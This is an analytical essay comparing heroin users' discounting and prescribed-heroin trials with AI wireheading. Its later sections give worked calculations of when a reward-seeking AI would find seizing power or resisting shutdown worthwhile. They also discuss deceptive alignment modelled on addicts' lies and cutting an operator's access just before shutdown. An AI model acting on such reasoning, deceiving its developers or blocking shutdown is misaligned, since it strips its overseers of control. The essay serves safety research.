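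Madden, Petry and colleagues (1997), in *Impulsive and self-control choices in opiate-dependent patients and non-drug-using control participants*, offered opiate-dependent patients and non-users of similar age, education and IQ imaginary choices between $1,000 later and less money immediately. The delays ran from one week to 25 years. The patients discounted delayed money more steeply than the non-users did, and they discounted $1,000 worth of delayed heroin more steeply still.

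Madden, Bickel and Jacobs (1999), in *Discounting of Delayed Rewards in Opioid-Dependent Outpatients*, found the same difference between heroin and money. A hyperbolic curve also fitted the patients' choices better than a fixed discount rate did. This matches the familiar pattern of someone who sincerely plans to stop next month and then changes their mind when next month arrives.

*Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (Kirby, Petry and Bickel, 1999) compared 56 heroin addicts with 60 people of similar age. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving a reward they had chosen, so their answers could have real consequences. The addicts' discount rates were on average twice as high.

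Nkrumah, Wetzel and colleagues (2026) found a similar ratio in *White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine*, which tested 16 opioid-dependent patients on prescribed substitutes and 53 non-smoking controls. The average *k* was 0.084 per day for the patients and 0.045 for the controls. At those rates, €100 due in 30 days is worth about €28 now to a patient and €43 to a control. The opioid group was small and older than the controls, and most of its members had also been dependent on other drugs, so the exact ratio means little.

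These tests are useful for comparing groups, but they don't measure how far ahead people plan in ordinary life. At the controls' average discount rate, €100 due in a year would be worth less than €6 today. Nobody who valued the future that way would train for a career or save for old age, yet healthy people do both. So a high *k* for small sums of money doesn't show that someone can't pursue a long-term project.

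The groups also overlap a good deal. In *Substance related disorders are associated with impaired valuation of delayed gratification*, Kluwe-Schiavon, Viola and colleagues combined 49 comparisons between non-users and people with alcohol or drug disorders. Non-users were more patient by an average of 0.70 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.22), with no robust differences between drugs. If patience follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a gap of that size means about a quarter of people with a disorder are more patient than the average non-user.

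It is unclear how much of the gap the drugs cause, because impatient people may be more likely to become addicted. Kluwe-Schiavon and colleagues found larger gaps among people who had started using early or who had other psychiatric conditions, which fits that explanation. *Pharmacological Modulation of Temporal Discounting*, a review of drug experiments, reports that doses of 5 to 20 milligrams of the opioid oxycodone had no effect on discounting. This also fits, but experiments with a few doses can't establish what years of use would do.

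*Efficacy of Pharmacological Interventions in Targeting Decision-Making Impairments across Substance and Behavioral Addictions* describes an analysis of about 15 studies in which current opioid users made worse decisions than non-users, by about half a standard deviation. Former users did about as badly, which could mean that they were poor decision-makers before they took the drug or that it did lasting damage. Velo and colleagues (2026) conclude that impulsivity is both a risk factor for addiction and a possible result of it, and that only studies that follow people over time can separate the two.

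### What a secure supply changes

Withdrawal is a clearer cause of short-sightedness, because researchers have tested the same people with and without an opioid. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* describes an experiment in which Giordano and colleagues studied 13 patients taking buprenorphine, a long-acting opioid that doctors prescribe in place of heroin. The patients made choices two hours after a dose and five days after one, when it had worn off, and repeated each condition four times over eight weeks. In withdrawal they discounted both money and heroin more steeply, at every amount from $100 to $10,000.

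Another 13 people started the experiment but didn't finish, so the result comes from the half who kept to its rules. It still suggests that street users are short-sighted partly because they run out of the drug. Someone already in withdrawal has an urgent reason to choose relief today over almost anything next month.

Trials of prescribed heroin test how a secure supply affects users' lives. Switzerland began offering it in the mid-1990s to users for whom other treatments had failed, and several countries followed. The patients were among the most severely affected users, so these trials avoid the Glasgow study's problem of selecting people who were already doing well.

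| Trial | Design | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, from the mid-1990s | Prescribed heroin for users whom other treatments had failed | Patients stayed in treatment; less crime and better health |
| Germany, 2003–2005 | 1,032 patients in seven cities, given heroin or methadone | 67% of the heroin group still in treatment after 12 months |
| Canada (NAOMI) | Injected heroin compared with oral methadone, in Montreal and Vancouver | Less street heroin, less crime, less money spent on drugs, better health |
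| Britain (RIOTT) | Six months at three sites | Less street heroin and better retention than with standard substitutes |

The German figures come from *Substitution treatment for opioid addicts in Germany* and the British ones from *'This is hardcore'*, a study of a later heroin clinic in Middlesbrough. *NAOMI* (Gartry, Oviedo-Joekes and colleagues, 2009) describes the design of the Canadian study, and *Yet they failed to do so* lists its results. In an older, less encouraging British trial, patients who received heroin stayed in treatment longer than those on methadone but kept injecting regularly and using illicit opiates.

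Crime fell because users who get heroin from a clinic no longer have to find money for it every day. The evidence on work is weaker. *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy*, which argues strongly for prescribed heroin, reports that patients in the international trials were more likely to have homes and jobs. Jozaghi (2014) interviewed 16 patients from the Vancouver trials for *SALOME gave my dignity back* and found that some had taken jobs or volunteer posts and many were back in touch with their families. But patients who did well may have been more likely to agree to a long interview. Patients also had to inject under supervision at a clinic, which makes it harder to hold a full-time job.

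A secure supply may not explain all of these gains. The patients also received regular medical care and, in Germany, psychological and social support. Some might have improved anyway, since people often enter treatment when their lives are at their worst. Methadone patients in the Canadian trial did well too. The clinic reliably supplied them with methadone, another opioid, so their results fit the idea that a dependable opioid supply matters more than heroin in particular.

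Long-term maintenance on other prescribed opioids is much more common than maintenance on prescribed heroin. *Patients in long-term maintenance therapy for drug use in Italy* surveyed 1,091 people taking methadone or buprenorphine at sixteen clinics, who had been using drugs for an average of 14.5 years. A Joseph Rowntree Foundation review counted only about 448 people receiving prescribed heroin in the entire United Kingdom.

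A secure supply also protects users from overdose. The body becomes tolerant with regular use, which is how Halsted could perform surgery while taking a daily dose that might kill a beginner. Tolerance fades when the supply stops, so a previously safe dose can be fatal after a break. Street heroin adds to the danger because its strength varies from bag to bag.

That danger has grown since the best-known studies of controlled use. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* reports that opioid-related deaths doubled in the United States and Scotland within ten years. In North America, fentanyl, which is many times stronger than heroin, has replaced much of the street supply. The Glasgow researchers finished their interviews in 1999. Someone with the same job, habits and caution as their participants who bought heroin in the city today might not survive seven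 years of use.

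## How far the comparison with drug users carries over to AI

Both sides of the dispute about wireheading use drug users as evidence. One side expects a wirehead to be about as dangerous as an addict, who may rob a shop but won't take over a country. The other points out that addicts plan, lie and steal to keep their supply, and that an AI doing the same with more ability would be much harder to stop. Most differences between people and machines make an AI wirehead more dangerous than a human one.

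### The same example on both sides

The participant who opened *AGI and Wireheading* argued that an AI able to edit its own motives would be harmless because, like an animal, it would still seek reward and avoid pain. On this view, it would get itself hooked on something easy and remove whatever hurt, and it would have no reason to give itself malign goals. But the same post begins by noting that, to get more drugs, addicts do things they would once have found unconscionable. The comparison is therefore a reason to expect limited harm only if an AI's opportunities to do harm are as limited as an addict's.

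In his talk *The Wirehead Problem*, Tim Tyler points out that a wirehead may have to work to maintain its pleasure. Heroin addicts have a short cut to reward, but they still need money for the next dose, which can lead to crime and violence. An AI would need electricity, hardware and people's permission to keep running. Tyler also compares wireheads with bank robbers and counterfeiters, who bypass productive work and go directly for the money society uses to reward it. In one way the counterfeiter is a better model for an AI than the addict, because counterfeiting doesn't impair judgement as heroin does.

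Functional drug users like Halsted still planned ahead, and one clear case is enough to refute the claim that any mind with direct access to reward must stop planning.

Even people whose drug use is ruining them may be using drugs as a means to an end. The review *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* concludes that habit and compulsion matter less in human addiction than deliberate choices made while feeling bad. Animals that keep seeking a drug despite punishment seem to do so because they value the drug highly, not because they ignore the punishment. On this account, addicts can still connect actions with results, but misery makes the drug seem worth more to them than staying off it.

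None of this shows that a wireheading AI would seize power. The functional drug users in the Glasgow and English studies used their foresight to keep their jobs and hide their drug use.

### Addicts as single-minded maximisers

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner (2021) made the most detailed comparison between addicts and dangerous AIs. Nadia Mir-Montazeri had treated addicts as a doctor on a psychiatric ward. Their example is Dave, a composite of several patients. He started using drugs, mostly heroin, at 14 and became homeless after fights with his family. He keeps coming home in tears to ask for a few nights on the couch, then disappears a few days later with the family's money and valuables.

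Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner examine whether addicts fit Nick Bostrom's thesis that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five: staying alive, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner find the last two in addicts, along with a weak form of goal preservation. Drug users form a culture that keeps its distance from the rest of society, which makes it harder for any of them to stop. The two writers admit that calling this goal preservation is a stretch, since individual users probably don't intend the effect. Addicts don't try to become smarter, presumably because that is harder than the other goals.

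Staying alive is also missing from the list of matches. The argument that a wirehead would seize power depends on the wirehead protecting its own operation, and an agent that gathered resources but neglected its survival would be much easier to stop. However, the gap may come from the choice of patients more than from addiction itself, because a psychiatric ward treats people whose drug use has gone badly wrong. Users who ration their doses and plan around the risks do look after themselves.

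Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner explain an addict's lies in a few steps:

1. The addict wants the drug, and family, friends and doctors want the addict to stop.
2. The addict needs shelter, money or a prescription from those same people.
3. They will help only as long as they believe the addict shares their aim.
4. The addict therefore acts as if that were true, gets what is needed, and goes back to the drug.

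These steps require only a goal that other people oppose, dependence on those people, and enough foresight to predict what they will believe. An AI wirehead whose operators control its electricity would meet all of these conditions. The comparison is still imperfect, because training can change an AI's goals and addicts face no comparable threat. Researchers use "deceptive alignment" for an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals so that training won't change its own.

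The two writers also warn that we find addicts easy to understand because they are human, whereas an AI could badly misread an instruction without intending to deceive. Their other main reservation is that addicts' mental abilities tend to decline as addiction progresses. This limits the harm addicts can do, but an AI has no such limit by default.

### Would high reward disrupt a machine's thinking?

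In *AGI and Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes thought a wireheading AI might or might not be dangerous, and told an optimistic and a pessimistic story about whether it could get too high to act. In the optimistic story, people can't think straight during an intense high because the brain's dopamine system is involved in ordinary thinking, which a flood of dopamine disrupts. If AIs share that property, a wireheading AI isn't really thinking, and someone can turn it off. In the pessimistic story, the AI thinks normally however high its reward goes, either because its designers wanted that or as a side effect of some other choice, so it could take control of its off-switch.

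The closest human cases come from questionable experiments in the 1960s, which The Next Web describes. The researcher Robert Heath let patients with electrodes in their brains press buttons to stimulate their reward centres. The patients reported extreme pleasure and an overwhelming urge to press again, and a journalist later called them "zombies". But Heath had implanted the electrodes because the patients had debilitating illnesses such as epilepsy or schizophrenia, so these cases are poor evidence of how well a healthy brain could plan under stimulation.

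In many machines, reward affects thinking less than it does in the brain. The fence-painting robot adds up predicted rewards just as accurately with 1,000 blue pixels as with 300. The optimistic story is more plausible for an AI that keeps learning from a reward it has fixed at the maximum. If every action earns the same reward, the AI can't use reward to learn which actions work, and its skills may become outdated as the world changes. A far-sighted AI could foresee this and switch off its own learning, or set up its defences before fixing the reward. People do something similar when they lock the door and pay the rent before taking a drug.

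Byrnes returned to the comparison in *Reward button alignment* (2025), which examines a plan to control an AI with a button that triggers its reward. After a few presses the AI would want more, as a person does after a few doses of an addictive drug, and its owners could then offer presses in exchange for work. They might give it $100,000, promise a press if it turned the money into $1 billion, and spend a year checking for crimes before pressing the button. Byrnes calls this a terrible plan because the AI would seize the button once it could, and might wipe out humanity to prevent interference.

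A commenter on *Reward button alignment* argues that an AI hooked on reward would be worse than a drug addict in one important way. Drugs make addicts duller and weaker, but a well-designed reward makes an AI more capable, so the AI would keep getting better at obtaining reward. That holds only while the AI needs skill to earn its reward. Once it can press its own reward button, it gets the reward whether or not it has learned anything, so it might improve steadily until it took control of the button and then stop improving. It would still be dangerous, because it would be near the height of its abilities when it decided how to protect its supply of reward.

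In the same discussion, Byrnes distinguishes wanting someone to press the button from wanting reward itself, and doesn't count the first as a motive to wirehead. The difference could affect what the AI did after a takeover, such as whether it kept people alive as enthusiastic button-pressers or built a robot to press the button. In both cases it would have a reason to guard the button.

Designers could try to limit an AI's abilities the way intoxication limits an addict's. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner mention the idea of cutting an AI's access to computing power as its accumulated reward rises. This would work only if the AI couldn't undo the link, and a far-sighted AI would see the link as a threat to its reward. *Wireheading as containment*, an online discussion, considers making each tick of an AI's clock feel like a thousand years. That makes the problem worse, because the AI still has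 a next tick to protect, and that tick is now worth a thousand years to it. The discussion then turns to an AI that can't represent a next moment at all. Such an AI would have nothing to guard, but it also couldn't plan, so it would be of little use.

### Withdrawal, friends, power and lifespan

Withdrawal makes drug users desperate and short-sighted, as the buprenorphine experiment showed. A machine need not have anything like it. If the robot's reward falls from 1,000 to 300, its discount factor stays the same, so it doesn't become more impatient. Byrnes wonders whether developers could build an AI that wanted its button pressed without feeling much anxiety when nobody pressed it. It would have less reason for the reckless theft that gets addicts caught, but would keep the patience that a long plan needs. This probably makes a far-sighted agent more dangerous, because patience makes it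 harder to catch.

Drug users develop tolerance. They need more of a drug over time to get the same effect, which makes the habit more expensive. A machine need not have this problem, because a reward of 1 in its memory is still 1 after ten years, so supplying it need not take more resources. The machine may still seek more resources to make the supply more certain, as the ten-paperclip agent did.

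Addicts also keep most of the motives they had before they were addicted. In the Numenta exchange, Byrnes pointed out that they still have a strong drive not to kill their friends. Developers might build a similar drive into an AI, but he thought this much less certain, and every AI programmer in the world would have to do it.

An addict's other motives can also produce a wish to quit. When a commenter on *Reward button alignment* raised this, Byrnes replied that under the button plan, developers would remove the competing drives before introducing the button. He compared the result to clinical depression, in which everything a person used to enjoy loses its appeal. An AI in that state would have no wish to recover and nobody it wanted to spare. In this respect, the comparison with addicts makes AI look safer than it is, unless designers add goals that restrain it. Other goals that survive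 wireheading could also create dangers.

Drug users don't take over the world partly because they are too weak. No addict could defeat the police and capture a country's heroin supply, so the behaviour of addicts doesn't show what they would do if they could. Tyler thinks wireheads of all kinds are usually in a minority because society acts against them, chiefly through policing and surveillance. Similar measures restrain a weak AI, and the comparison with drug users is fairly good for an AI of that kind. As an AI becomes more capable than the people watching it, the behaviour of addicts becomes a worse guide to what it will do.

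An AI could also last much longer than a drug user. A 40-year-old user has at most a few more decades to live, while a machine with replaceable parts could run for far longer. To an agent that values all years equally, 10,000 years of secure reward are worth 200 times as much as 50. A longer life therefore makes a takeover more attractive, provided the agent gives distant years significant weight.

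### Could a guaranteed supply keep an AI peaceful?

Prescribed heroin reduced crime among the patients who received it. If wireheads are dangerous because of what they must do to secure their reward, people could provide it for them. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner draw a parallel with methadone and buprenorphine, and suggest that developers who found a harmful goal in an AI might offer it a less harmful substitute. They concede that a paperclip maximiser might accept nothing but paperclips. A wirehead should be easier to satisfy, because storing a high number in a computer's memory takes almost no resources.

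*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* makes the fullest argument for such a guarantee. It compares reward-seeking to hunger, which good people feel too, though almost anyone would lie or steal if they couldn't eat otherwise. The essay applies this to Alex, the AI in a takeover scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Alex sometimes cheats for reward, and the developers punish the cheating they catch. This trains Alex to cheat in ways they can't catch, until it is confident enough to seize control. The essay argues that guaranteed high scores would leave Alex with little reason to cheat.

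If the promised reward is worth 99% of the best outcome, Alex should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times the probability it assigns to the developers keeping their promise. If it is 95% confident that they will, it needs about a 94% chance of success.

This calculation assumes that the AI wants a reward for each task separately. A far-sighted wirehead also wants all its future rewards. Suppose it values every year equally, expects a 2% chance each year that people will permanently end the arrangement, and expects a takeover to cut that yearly risk to 0.01%. Cooperation would then bring an average of 50 years of reward and a successful takeover 10,000, so the wirehead should attempt a takeover if the chance of success is above 0.5%. To raise that threshold to 94%, people would have to make a promise that lasted 9,400 years on average.

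One commenter on *Reward button alignment* thinks that training AIs to seek reward might still help for a while, because reward-seekers could be easier to manage than AIs scheming towards long-term goals. But the commenter generally has in mind AIs that care only about the current training episode, and so have less reason to seize control of the reward process.

A far-sighted wirehead would also have reasons to distrust the promise. In a passage Byrnes quotes from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that the operators might change their minds, demand better work, fail to notice that the AI had done its part, or become incapacitated. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* adds that developers have so much influence over an AI's beliefs that it might doubt they had really rewarded it in the past. It might also expect them to stop rewarding it once they no longer needed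 its trust. The heroin users who refused to sign Dalgarno's consent form reasoned in a similar way.

Bostrom described one arrangement in which a fairly reliable promise might be enough to make an AI cooperate. The operators would hold tokens, secret numbers that the AI valued for their own sake and couldn't forge. They would hand these out steadily and destroy the rest if the AI tried to seize them. The first token would give the AI 99% of all the utility it could ever have, and each later token would give it 99% of what remained. The AI would cooperate if rebelling carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating carried less than a 1% risk. Cooperation would be worth more than 98.01% of the maximum (0.99 × 0.99), while rebellion would be worth at most 98% if losing that token meant losing them all.

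The arrangement works because nearly everything the AI wants arrives with the next token, so it has little reason to care about later ones. But the margin is thin, because if the AI saw a 3% risk that the operators would fail to deliver, a rebellion with a 2% risk could look better. Byrnes notes that developers can't simply give an AI a utility function of this kind. He thinks other training methods could produce something similar, but that the tokens would be only slightly better than a button on a wall.

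*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, and would prefer a likely modest payment to an unlikely victory. But if people can revoke the payments, cooperating is also risky, and a risk-averse wirehead would have to compare that risk with the risk of fighting.

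Developers would also have to keep the AI satisfied. An AI with guaranteed reward might work less hard, and *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* warns that training it to try harder could cause "hedonic adaptation", after which easily provided rewards would no longer satisfy it. This would be the AI equivalent of drug tolerance. Finding the right reward may also be difficult. The essay reports that Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own when the procedure was tried on it.

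Heroin clinics can work with an imperfect promise of supply because their patients have no better option. A patient who distrusts the clinic can go back to street heroin, but can't gain permanent control of the supply. The trials therefore support guaranteed reward for an AI that is too weak to take over, which is the main case the satiation essay discusses. They give little reason to expect that guaranteed reward would keep a far-sighted AI peaceful if it could secure its own supply.

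The example of drug users shows that wireheading and planning can coexist, but not how likely this is in a machine. Drug users all have the same basic kind of brain, so even a reliable count of those who still function well would describe only one design. Developers could build one AI whose thinking breaks down at maximum reward and another whose thinking is unaffected.

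## How discounting changes the value of seizing power

An agent that seizes power gives up reward or takes a risk now so that its reward will be safer later. An agent that cares little about later rewards has little reason to do this, so some people have proposed making AIs safe by making them impatient. Steep discounting removes the motive for slow takeovers that require large sacrifices or risks. It protects much less when an attempt is quick and requires little sacrifice or risk, or when the agent expects people to shut it down very soon.

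### The case for an impatient AI

In one online discussion, a participant pointed out that if agents discount at different rates, the most patient ones will determine almost the whole future. Another participant therefore suggested giving every AI "a rather steep discount rate". People could then control AIs by trading with them, because an impatient AI would spend its earnings on immediate pleasures: "Agents with a high discount rate just aren't that interested in investing." A critic replied that the difficulty of controlling machines "has more to do with power than discount rates". On this view, a machine more powerful than people will probably get its way however it discounts.

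Bostrom (2012) makes the same point about investment in *The Superintelligent Will*. He says a superintelligence that already ruled the world might still leave some technologies undeveloped for several reasons, including a discount rate high enough to discourage investment.

A 2013 exchange applied the idea to wireheads, starting from the claim that a reinforcement learning agent would take over as much of the world as it needed to defend its wireheading. A sceptic asked why an agent that wanted bliss would make elaborate plans for a future self, and thought that anything patient enough to dominate the world was hardly a wirehead. The reply was that well-designed AIs run on planning rather than gratification, and that designers can choose how far ahead an AI plans. Designers could add a cutoff after which reward no longer counts. As they shortened it, the AI would create "less and less elaborate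 defenses for its future self". With a cutoff of zero, it would do nothing or act at random.

The participant who described the cutoff didn't think it was much of a solution, because an AI with a very short horizon isn't very useful and someone might try to improve it by raising the cutoff to a huge value. Researchers still take the general approach seriously. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on testing how AI models respond to shutdown requests, lists time-bounded objectives among the proposed ways to remove an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown.

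### What a secure reward is worth

How elaborate the defences would be depends on the resources they require and how much reward they protect. Suppose again that a wirehead gets a reward of 1 each day until someone shuts it down. Let h be the daily chance of shutdown and γ the daily discount factor.

1. Today's reward counts as 1.
2. The agent gets tomorrow's reward only if it survives the day, which has probability 1 − h, and it multiplies that reward by γ. Tomorrow's reward therefore counts as γ(1 − h).
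3. Each further day multiplies the value by γ(1 − h) again, so the expected total is V = 1 + γ(1 − h) + γ²(1 − h)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

Discounting has the same effect in this formula as a risk of shutdown. For example, a discount factor of 0.9 lowers the value of tomorrow's reward by as much as a 10% chance of shutdown. A takeover can remove the risk of shutdown, but the AI will still discount future rewards.

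Now suppose a takeover attempt costs the agent T days of reward. It succeeds with overall probability q, and otherwise the agent gets nothing more. Success brings a stream of reward worth V(after), but that stream starts T days late, so the attempt is worth q × γ^T × V(after). Leaving things alone is worth V(before). The attempt pays when

q × γ^T > V(before)/V(after).

Suppose, as in the undiscounted example, that a takeover cuts the daily risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.001%. With γ = 0.9, the reward stream is worth 9.17 before a takeover and 10.0 after it. An attempt that forfeits one day of reward is worth at most 0.9 × 10.0 = 9.0, which is less than 9.17, so the agent should not try even if it is certain to succeed. With γ = 0.999, the reward stream is worth 91 before a takeover and 990 after it, and an attempt that forfeits 30 days of reward is worthwhile if its chance of success is above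 about 9.5%.

| γ per day | Value before | Value after | Chance needed if no reward is lost | Chance needed if 30 days are lost | Most days worth losing if success is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 10.0 | 92% | Never pays | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 99.9 | 50% | 68% | 68 |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 990 | 9.2% | 9.5% | About 2,390 (6.5 years) |
| 0.9999 | 99.0 | 9,091 | 1.1% | 1.1% | About 45,200 (124 years) |

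Even mild discounting greatly raises the chance of success an agent needs for seizing power to be worthwhile. An agent that values all days equally needs only a 0.1% chance. An agent with γ = 0.999 still has an effective horizon of almost three years, but it needs a chance about 90 times as high.

The chance q covers the whole attempt, including 30 days of preparation. At a 1% daily risk, the agent has a 74% chance of surviving the preparation. For the agent with γ = 0.999, q must reach 9.5%, so the takeover itself must have about a 13% chance of success.

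The same formula gives the value of smaller defences. Suppose a backup generator would cut the daily risk from 1% to 0.9%. With γ = 0.9, the generator raises the value of the reward stream from 9.17 to 9.25, so the agent would give up about two hours' reward for it. With γ = 0.999, the value rises from 91 to 100, and the agent would give up nine days' reward. This supports the claim in the 2013 exchange that defences become less elaborate as the horizon shrinks. But they don't disappear, because any defence that takes away no reward and carries no risk is worth having whenever γ is above 0.

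Discounting also doesn't make an agent lose interest in expansion over time. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future exponentially and is deciding whether to launch one more space probe 100 million years from now. Seen from today, the resources the probe would gather are worth almost nothing, but so are the resources needed to launch it. Both are discounted by the same factor, apart from a constant that includes the discount for the wait between launching the probe and receiving what it gathers, so the agent would still launch the probe when the time came. A wirehead likewise weighs the resources a defence requires against a benefit that arrives a fixed time later, so the comparison is the same on day 1,000 as on day 1.

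Hyperbolic discounting protects less than its steep short-run drop suggests. If k is 1 per day, an agent values tomorrow's reward at half of today's, as an agent with γ = 0.5 does, but its valuation falls much more slowly after that. It values a reward due in 30 days at 1/31 of today's, or about 3%, while the agent with γ = 0.5 values it at less than a billionth. With the same shutdown risks as before, the hyperbolic agent values its reward stream at 4.65 without a takeover. If a takeover means giving up 30 days of reward, success is worth 7.52, so the attempt is worth more than doing nothing if its chance of success is above 62%. The agent with γ = 0.5 would not make the attempt, whatever its chance of success.

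The hyperbolic agent might still keep putting off the takeover. If success is certain, starting today is worth 7.52, but enjoying today's reward and starting tomorrow is worth 8.41, even allowing for the risk of shutdown in the meantime. The agent will face the same choice tomorrow, so it could keep planning a takeover without ever starting one, much as some drug users always plan to quit next month.

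### Attempts that cost no reward

The agent with γ = 0.9 refused a guaranteed takeover because it would have lost a day's reward. A wireheading agent may not have to give up any reward, which would remove one of the main reasons not to seize power. The robot with a blue card over its lens gets 1,000 pixels a second whatever else it does, so it can spend all day planning a takeover and still collect the maximum. An honest fence-painting robot would have to stop painting to plan, and would lose reward while it did.

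If the agent loses no reward, γ^T drops out of the condition and only the ratio of the two values matters. For γ = 0.9 that ratio is 9.17/10.0, so the agent should make the attempt if its chance of success is above 92%. This threshold is still useful protection against an AI that is unsure whether it would win, but it does little against one far more capable than the people guarding it.

The critic who thought power mattered more than discount rates was therefore right about very capable agents. Greater power raises the chance of success and shortens the attempt. As the reward lost approaches zero and success approaches certainty, an attempt becomes worthwhile for any agent that gives the future some weight and would be safer afterwards. For weaker agents, the discount rate can determine whether an attempt is worthwhile. With a 60% chance of success and no reward lost, an agent should try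 if γ = 0.99 but not if γ = 0.9.

Delays can still protect people if a takeover requires the agent to interrupt its own reward, for example by shutting down while it moves to another computer. The agent with γ = 0.9 would accept an interruption of at most about 20 hours, even if success were certain. Designers could try to make such interruptions unavoidable, but the agent would have a reason to look for ways to keep receiving reward during the move.

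### When shutdown is near

The examples so far assume a 1% daily risk of shutdown, and the protection weakens quickly as that risk rises. At a 50% daily risk, an agent with γ = 0.9 values its reward stream at only 1/(1 − 0.45), or 1.82, while a successful takeover would still be worth 10.0. An attempt that forgoes one day of reward is then worthwhile if its overall chance of success is above about 20%, whereas at a 1% risk the same attempt was never worthwhile.

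An impatient agent that people usually leave alone could therefore become dangerous when they announce that they will switch it off, because it then has much less to lose, even though its discount factor stays the same.

Very steep discounting gives some protection even then. A perfectly secure reward is worth at most 1/(1 − γ), and an agent that is sure to get today's reward has at least 1 to lose. If an attempt means giving up today's reward, success is worth at most γ/(1 − γ), which is above 1 only if γ is above 0.5. An agent with γ of 0.5 or less should therefore take today's reward and accept shutdown tonight. But if the operators will shut it down before it collects today's reward, the agent has nothing to lose, and any attempt with some chance of success is worth making.

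Operators can partly avoid this problem by not warning the agent before they shut it down. They could also keep giving it reward until they switch it off, so that an attempt to seize power would always put some reward at risk. Both measures fail if the agent can predict the shutdown from other evidence, such as the fact that it has stopped doing its job.

### Steps, seconds and the speed of a takeover

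Because γ applies per step, the same value can make one agent patient and another extremely short-sighted. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 days for an agent that makes one decision a day and 10 seconds for an agent that makes ten decisions a second. The fast agent values a reward due in one minute at about 0.2% of an immediate one. It would need a γ of about 0.9999999988 to have an effective horizon of 1,000 days.

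If the fast agent faces a 1% daily risk of shutdown, its risk in any tenth of a second is about one in 86 million, so a takeover would add almost nothing to the reward it expects within its horizon. Even if the agent lost no reward during the attempt, trying would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above about 99.9999%. If it lost even one step of reward, trying would not be worthwhile even if success were certain.

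The same agent could behave very differently if someone were about to shut it down. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will shut it down within the next second, and that it has some instant way to make itself safe from shutdown. By the agent's own values, this is now worth trying if the chance of success is above about 13%. Such an agent wouldn't spend a month preparing a revolt, but it might lock a door or cut off an operator's access at the last moment. Its operators might see no warning signs, because it would have had no reason to prepare.

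Whether seizing power is worthwhile for an agent depends on how long its horizon is compared with the time a takeover needs. An agent with γ = 0.99 per day has almost no interest in a plan that means giving up ten years of reward, because the discount factor over ten years is about 10⁻¹⁶. If the plan means giving up only a week of reward, the factor is 0.93 and a 54% chance of success is enough to make it worthwhile. A discount factor that makes an AI safe when a takeover would require building factories and recruiting allies may not do so when a takeover requires only a week of hacking. As AIs become faster and more capable, developers would have to shorten the horizon to keep the same protection.

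### How many goals favour staying switched on?

These calculations apply to a wirehead whose reward is known. A group of theorems covers the broader question of how many possible goals make it best to avoid shutdown, and whether the answer depends on γ.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the world as a finite set of states, each with its own reward. In its main example, an agent at a junction can enter the room on the left, enter the one on the right, or shut down permanently. The right room has two places where the agent can stay for good, while the left room has one, plus another that the agent has to leave after each visit.

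They define a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, on average, across a range of possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from state s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't influence, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2 and a resting place in the right-hand room has 2/3. The left-hand resting place has a power close to 2/3 for a very impatient agent (γ near 0) but only 7/12 for a very patient one (γ near 1), because the agent can visit the other place in that room only every second step. Which positions are powerful can therefore depend on how patient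 the agent is.

In their central argument, Turner and colleagues start with any set of rewards that makes shutdown the best choice, then swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a resting place in one of the rooms. Entering that room is now the best choice. A room with several resting places allows several such swaps, so more sets of rewards favour keeping options open than favour shutdown.

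One version of this result holds for every discount factor γ from 0 to 1, but only if the options after one choice contain an exact copy of the options after the other. Few realistic environments are that regular. A second version applies much more widely, including to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions make it best to avoid immediate death. This version assumes γ = 1, meaning the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues also prove that power changes smoothly near γ = 1, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with γ near 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

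Changing γ has a modest effect in the small example. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the next state, so shutdown is best for a third of random reward assignments. When γ is 1, shutdown is best for about 24% of them. The effect is much larger when there are many states the agent could stay in forever. With 999 such states besides shutdown, a patient agent would prefer shutdown for only one in a thousand random reward assignments.

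*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) makes the role of γ more explicit. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives an agent a random goal from those that fit its training, then put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down. The agent receives the reward for shutdown once, but it receives the reward for a state it can revisit on every visit. If the discounted number of visits is more than 1, swapping the two states' rewards turns a goal that leads the agent to shut down into one that leads it to avoid shutdown. With n such states, at least n out of every n + 1 goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

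A corridor with one resting place per step shows how n grows with γ. An agent that reaches a place after d steps and stays there makes γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ) discounted visits. With γ = 0.5, only the nearest place gives more than one discounted visit, so the theorem guarantees that at least half of the goals oppose shutdown. With γ = 0.9, the nearest 22 places qualify and the guaranteed share is 96%. With γ = 0.99, 459 places qualify and the share is 99.8%. The proof requires that no reward is negative, so the agent never gains by ceasing to exist. It also requires that the agent can't return to any state it visited in training.

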